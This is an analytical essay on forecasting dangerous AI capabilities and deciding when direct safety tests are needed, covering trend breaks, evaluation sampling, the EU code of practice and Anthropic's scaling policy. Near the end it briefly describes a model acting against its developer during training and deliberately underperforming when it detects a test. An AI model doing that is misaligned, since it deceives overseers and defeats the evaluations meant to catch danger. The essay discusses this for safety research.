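Suppose a surrogate model predicts that a new system will score 30 on a test of a dangerous capability, with a standard deviation of 15, and the safety threshold is 60. Suppose also that a missed crossing costs 20 times as much as a direct test, and that the test always detects a crossing. If $p$ is the probability that the system has crossed the threshold, the expected cost of skipping the test is $20p$ times the cost of running it. Testing therefore has the lower expected cost when $20p > 1$, or $p$ is above 5%.

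The threshold is two standard deviations above the forecast. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a score at least that high is 2.3%. If missing a crossing is as bad as the burden of running 20 tests, skipping the test has an expected loss equivalent to 0.46 tests. That is less than the burden of running one test, so testing isn't worthwhile.

Now add a 10% chance of a break that the model leaves out and that would carry the score over the threshold. The total becomes

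$$p = 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.023 \approx 0.12.$$

Skipping the test now costs 2.4 tests on average, so testing pays.

The standard deviation covers scatter around the curve and uncertainty about its parameters, assuming the curve has the right shape, so the fitted interval doesn't include that 10%. More results from before the break might reduce the standard deviation from 15 to 10. The smooth model's chance of a crossing would then fall to 0.1%, but the total chance would still be 10.1%.

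The forecaster has to estimate the chance of a break from something other than the fitted curve, such as the record of similar tests. If 3 of 30 earlier releases jumped by enough to cross such a gap, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 27%. That interval is wide, but nearly all of it lies above 2.8%, the chance above which testing is worthwhile in this example.

The decision depends more on how bad a miss would be. If a miss is more than 44 times as bad as having to run a test, the smooth model's 2.3% is enough to justify testing. If it is less than about 8 times as bad, even the 12% isn't enough. The break changes the decision only between those values. For a capability that could contribute to a catastrophe, a miss is probably far more than 44 times as bad, so a developer should test directly before release whatever the curve predicts. Forecasts are more useful for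 deciding when to run expensive tests during development, and when to start work on safeguards that take months to build.

The standard deviation may also be wrong. Typical misses in back-tests on stronger models have ranged from 8 to 20 points, and if the standard deviation were just over 18 instead of 15, the smooth model alone would reach 5%.

Direct tests can also miss a crossing. The main example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) is a test of exploiting a common kind of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws, but with a new scaffold it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. A test that misses more crossings is worth less to the developer. If the chance of a crossing is 12% and missing one is 20 times as bad as having to run the test, testing is worthwhile only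 if the test would detect at least 42% of crossings.

### Where to spend the next evaluations

A forecaster who can run only a few more evaluations could spread them evenly, put them near a suspected break, or run them on the most capable systems available. The choice matters for the invented scores from earlier sections. Based on only the first five, the rise may have begun at $z = 23$ with a slope of 20 points per unit, or at $z = 23.5$ with a slope of 40.

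| Next system tested | Score if the break is at 23 | Score if the break is at 23.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z = 21$ | 25% | 25% | 0 points |
| $z = 23.5$ | 35% | 25% | 10 points |
| $z = 25$ | 65% | 85% | 20 points |

Another test on the flat part would not help choose between the two explanations. A test near the break, at $z = 23.5$, would help, but a test beyond the current data, at $z = 25$, would separate them twice as well and would use a system closer to the ones the forecaster wants to predict. The test at 23.5 is better if no system at $z = 25$ exists yet, or if the forecaster mainly wants to know where the break occurred, for example to compare its position on several benchmarks.

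If every system still scores at chance, there is no known break to test around. The most capable system is then the most likely to show the start of a rise. Sampling it repeatedly, giving it hints or finetuning it may reveal progress that its ordinary score does not show.

Spreading evaluations evenly makes sense for estimating a whole curve within the range of existing systems. Zhang and colleagues developed a sampling method for this purpose. They divide the range of compute into $B$ bands and choose a set of models, $S$, that makes this quantity as large as possible within a budget:

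$$\Phi(S) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} v_b(S) + \lambda \sum_{b=1}^{B} \log\bigl(n_b(S) + \varepsilon\bigr).$$

Here $v_b$ is the estimated variance of the fitted sigmoid in the middle of band $b$, and $n_b$ is the number of chosen models in that band. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much an even spread matters, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Adding a second model to a band raises the band's logarithm by about 0.69, while adding an eleventh raises it by only about 0.10, so the second sum increases most when models are added to bands that have few.

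To calculate the variance, the researchers start from a rough estimate of the sigmoid and work out how strongly a score at each level of compute would constrain the sigmoid's parameters. They assume the cost of evaluating a model is proportional to its parameter count. The program then repeatedly adds the model that brings the largest improvement for its cost, until it has spent the budget.

The method recovered nearly the same curves as testing every model, using about 20% of the full evaluation budget. 5% was enough on two of the six benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). The researchers checked the curves on models from the following period, within the range of compute they had already covered.

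The method spreads models over all the bands, so it would probably sample both sides of a large jump in the middle of that range. But it chooses models using their compute and size, not their scores, so a surprising result would not lead it to run more tests nearby. The researchers would then fit a sigmoid to the results, which could spread the jump over too wide a range. Dividing by cost also makes the method less likely to choose the largest models, which are often the ones nearest to a safety threshold.

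A jump caused by a new training method is even harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues draw the curve so that about 2% of models should lie above it. If the first model trained in a new way scores far above the curve, researchers may mistake it for one of that 2%. Zhang and colleagues note that a new training method would put too many models above the curve in the next period, and that researchers should then fit a new curve. For example, if 100 newer models included 5 that used a better method, about 7 might exceed the curve instead of 2. Developers would already have released those five models by the time researchers saw the excess.

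### Forecasts and margins in current policies

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice offers them one way to comply. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, commits developers who sign to defining "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do. The model must not yet have reached at least one of these tiers.

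Signatories also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. METR's (2025) template for company policies, which draws mainly on the code, has a separate section for these timelines. The code also lists forecasts of general trends, such as those in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, as evidence that developers can gather.

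None of these forecasts replaces a direct test. Signatories must evaluate the model itself before putting it on the market. This evaluation must include open-ended testing for unexpected abilities and may include human uplift studies. During development, they run lighter tests at points they set in advance, for example after a certain amount of training compute.

A lighter test can be worth running even if it is less thorough. Suppose one costs a tenth as much as the full test in the decision example, detects nine out of ten breaks and never gives a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a break falls from 10% to 1.1% and the total chance of a crossing falls to 3.3%, so the full test is no longer worth running. The average cost, including full tests after a warning and undetected crossings, is about 0.80 full tests, compared with 1 for always running the full test.

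Signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The code does not specify the size of the margin, but a forecaster could calculate one from past errors. The table uses the threshold of 60, the standard deviation of 15 and the 5% limit from the decision example.

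| Chance of a break that crosses the threshold | Highest forecast that justifies skipping the test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 35 |
| 2% | 32 |
| 4% | 25 |
| 5% or more | none |

A wider margin protects against ordinary errors and a small chance of a break. Once that chance reaches 5%, no margin is enough, because even a forecast of zero leaves too large a risk. The developer then needs a direct test, or evidence that a break is less likely.

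A developer's duty to act can begin before its model crosses a threshold. Signatories commit that if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, they will take measures before they proceed, such as adding safeguards or restricting release. "Soon" is undefined, so two developers with the same forecast could reach different decisions.

Developers' policies have moved away from fixed rules for each level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but did not specify how large this safety margin had to be.

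In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with separate analyses when a much more capable model arrives between reports.

Scores can change a lot in six months even without a break in the trend. On the hypothetical benchmark where GPT-5's predicted score is 20%, the best system would reach about 43% after six months of growth at the average rate. The separate analyses therefore matter most when a score is on the steep part of its curve.

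One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI systems that automate AI research, is itself a break in a trend. It is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. A doubling means two years' worth of progress in one year, relative to both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.

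Because the policy includes the word "expect", a forecast alone can meet this threshold, but it is difficult to check with a fitted curve. If the recent growth of Epoch AI's index is the baseline, the company would be looking for a rise of about 28 points a year. The two-line method that Ho and colleagues tested often raised false alarms, and a change in slope doesn't show whether automation caused it. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

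### Will the warning signs come first?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. The central objection in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) is that many safety cases depend on seeing precursor capabilities, simpler abilities that are supposed to appear before the dangerous one. If the precursors are absent, the developer concludes that it can safely train a somewhat larger model.

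A precursor capability can warn of a dangerous one only if the dangerous capability requires it, evaluators can get the model to show it in tests, and the gap between the two is long enough for at least one evaluation. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently establish these conditions with confidence. The gap may be shorter than the interval between tests. A single underlying change, such as a better training method, may produce both capabilities at once. The model may also reach the dangerous capability without the precursor.

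They concede that some abilities predictably come first. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated software with a backdoor. In such cases, a task with many steps can provide a long warning. In the ten-step example, the whole task needs 1,000 times as much compute as a single step to reach a 60% success rate. A developer who tests after every fourfold increase in compute would run about five tests between those two points.

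However, that gap is measured in compute, and better methods can shrink it. In the same example, three new methods that each catch half of the remaining errors would close the whole gap without more training compute. There would also be no warning if the steps always succeeded or failed together.

Barnett and Thiergart also objected in 2024 that evaluators had no track record of accurate forecasts. Researchers have since published several back-tests, but this short record includes large misses when reasoning models arrived. It supports modest extrapolations among similar models better than it supports a claim that the trend will not break.

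Some safety cases arguably don't need a forecast. Barnett and Thiergart accept that sufficiently thorough tests could catch a sudden increase in a model's potential for misuse before release, even if nobody had predicted it. The developer could then add safeguards or decide not to release the model. For this to work, the evaluators would have to be better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities, and the developer would have to prevent theft of the model.

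They do not think this reply works for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because such a model could do harm during training or internal use, before the final tests. It might also perform badly on purpose when it detects a test. They want regulators to require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with review by outside experts, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. The EU code partly does this by requiring developers to explain the assumptions behind their timelines.

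Testing saved copies of a model during training reduces the need for a forecast, because the developer only has to predict as far as the next test. Suppose the developer tests after every doubling of compute. If a precursor appears at 1.1 times the compute of the last test and a dangerous ability appears at 1.5 times, the developer will find both at the next test. More frequent tests would reveal the precursor first, but the developer would have to choose the interval before knowing how large the gap is.
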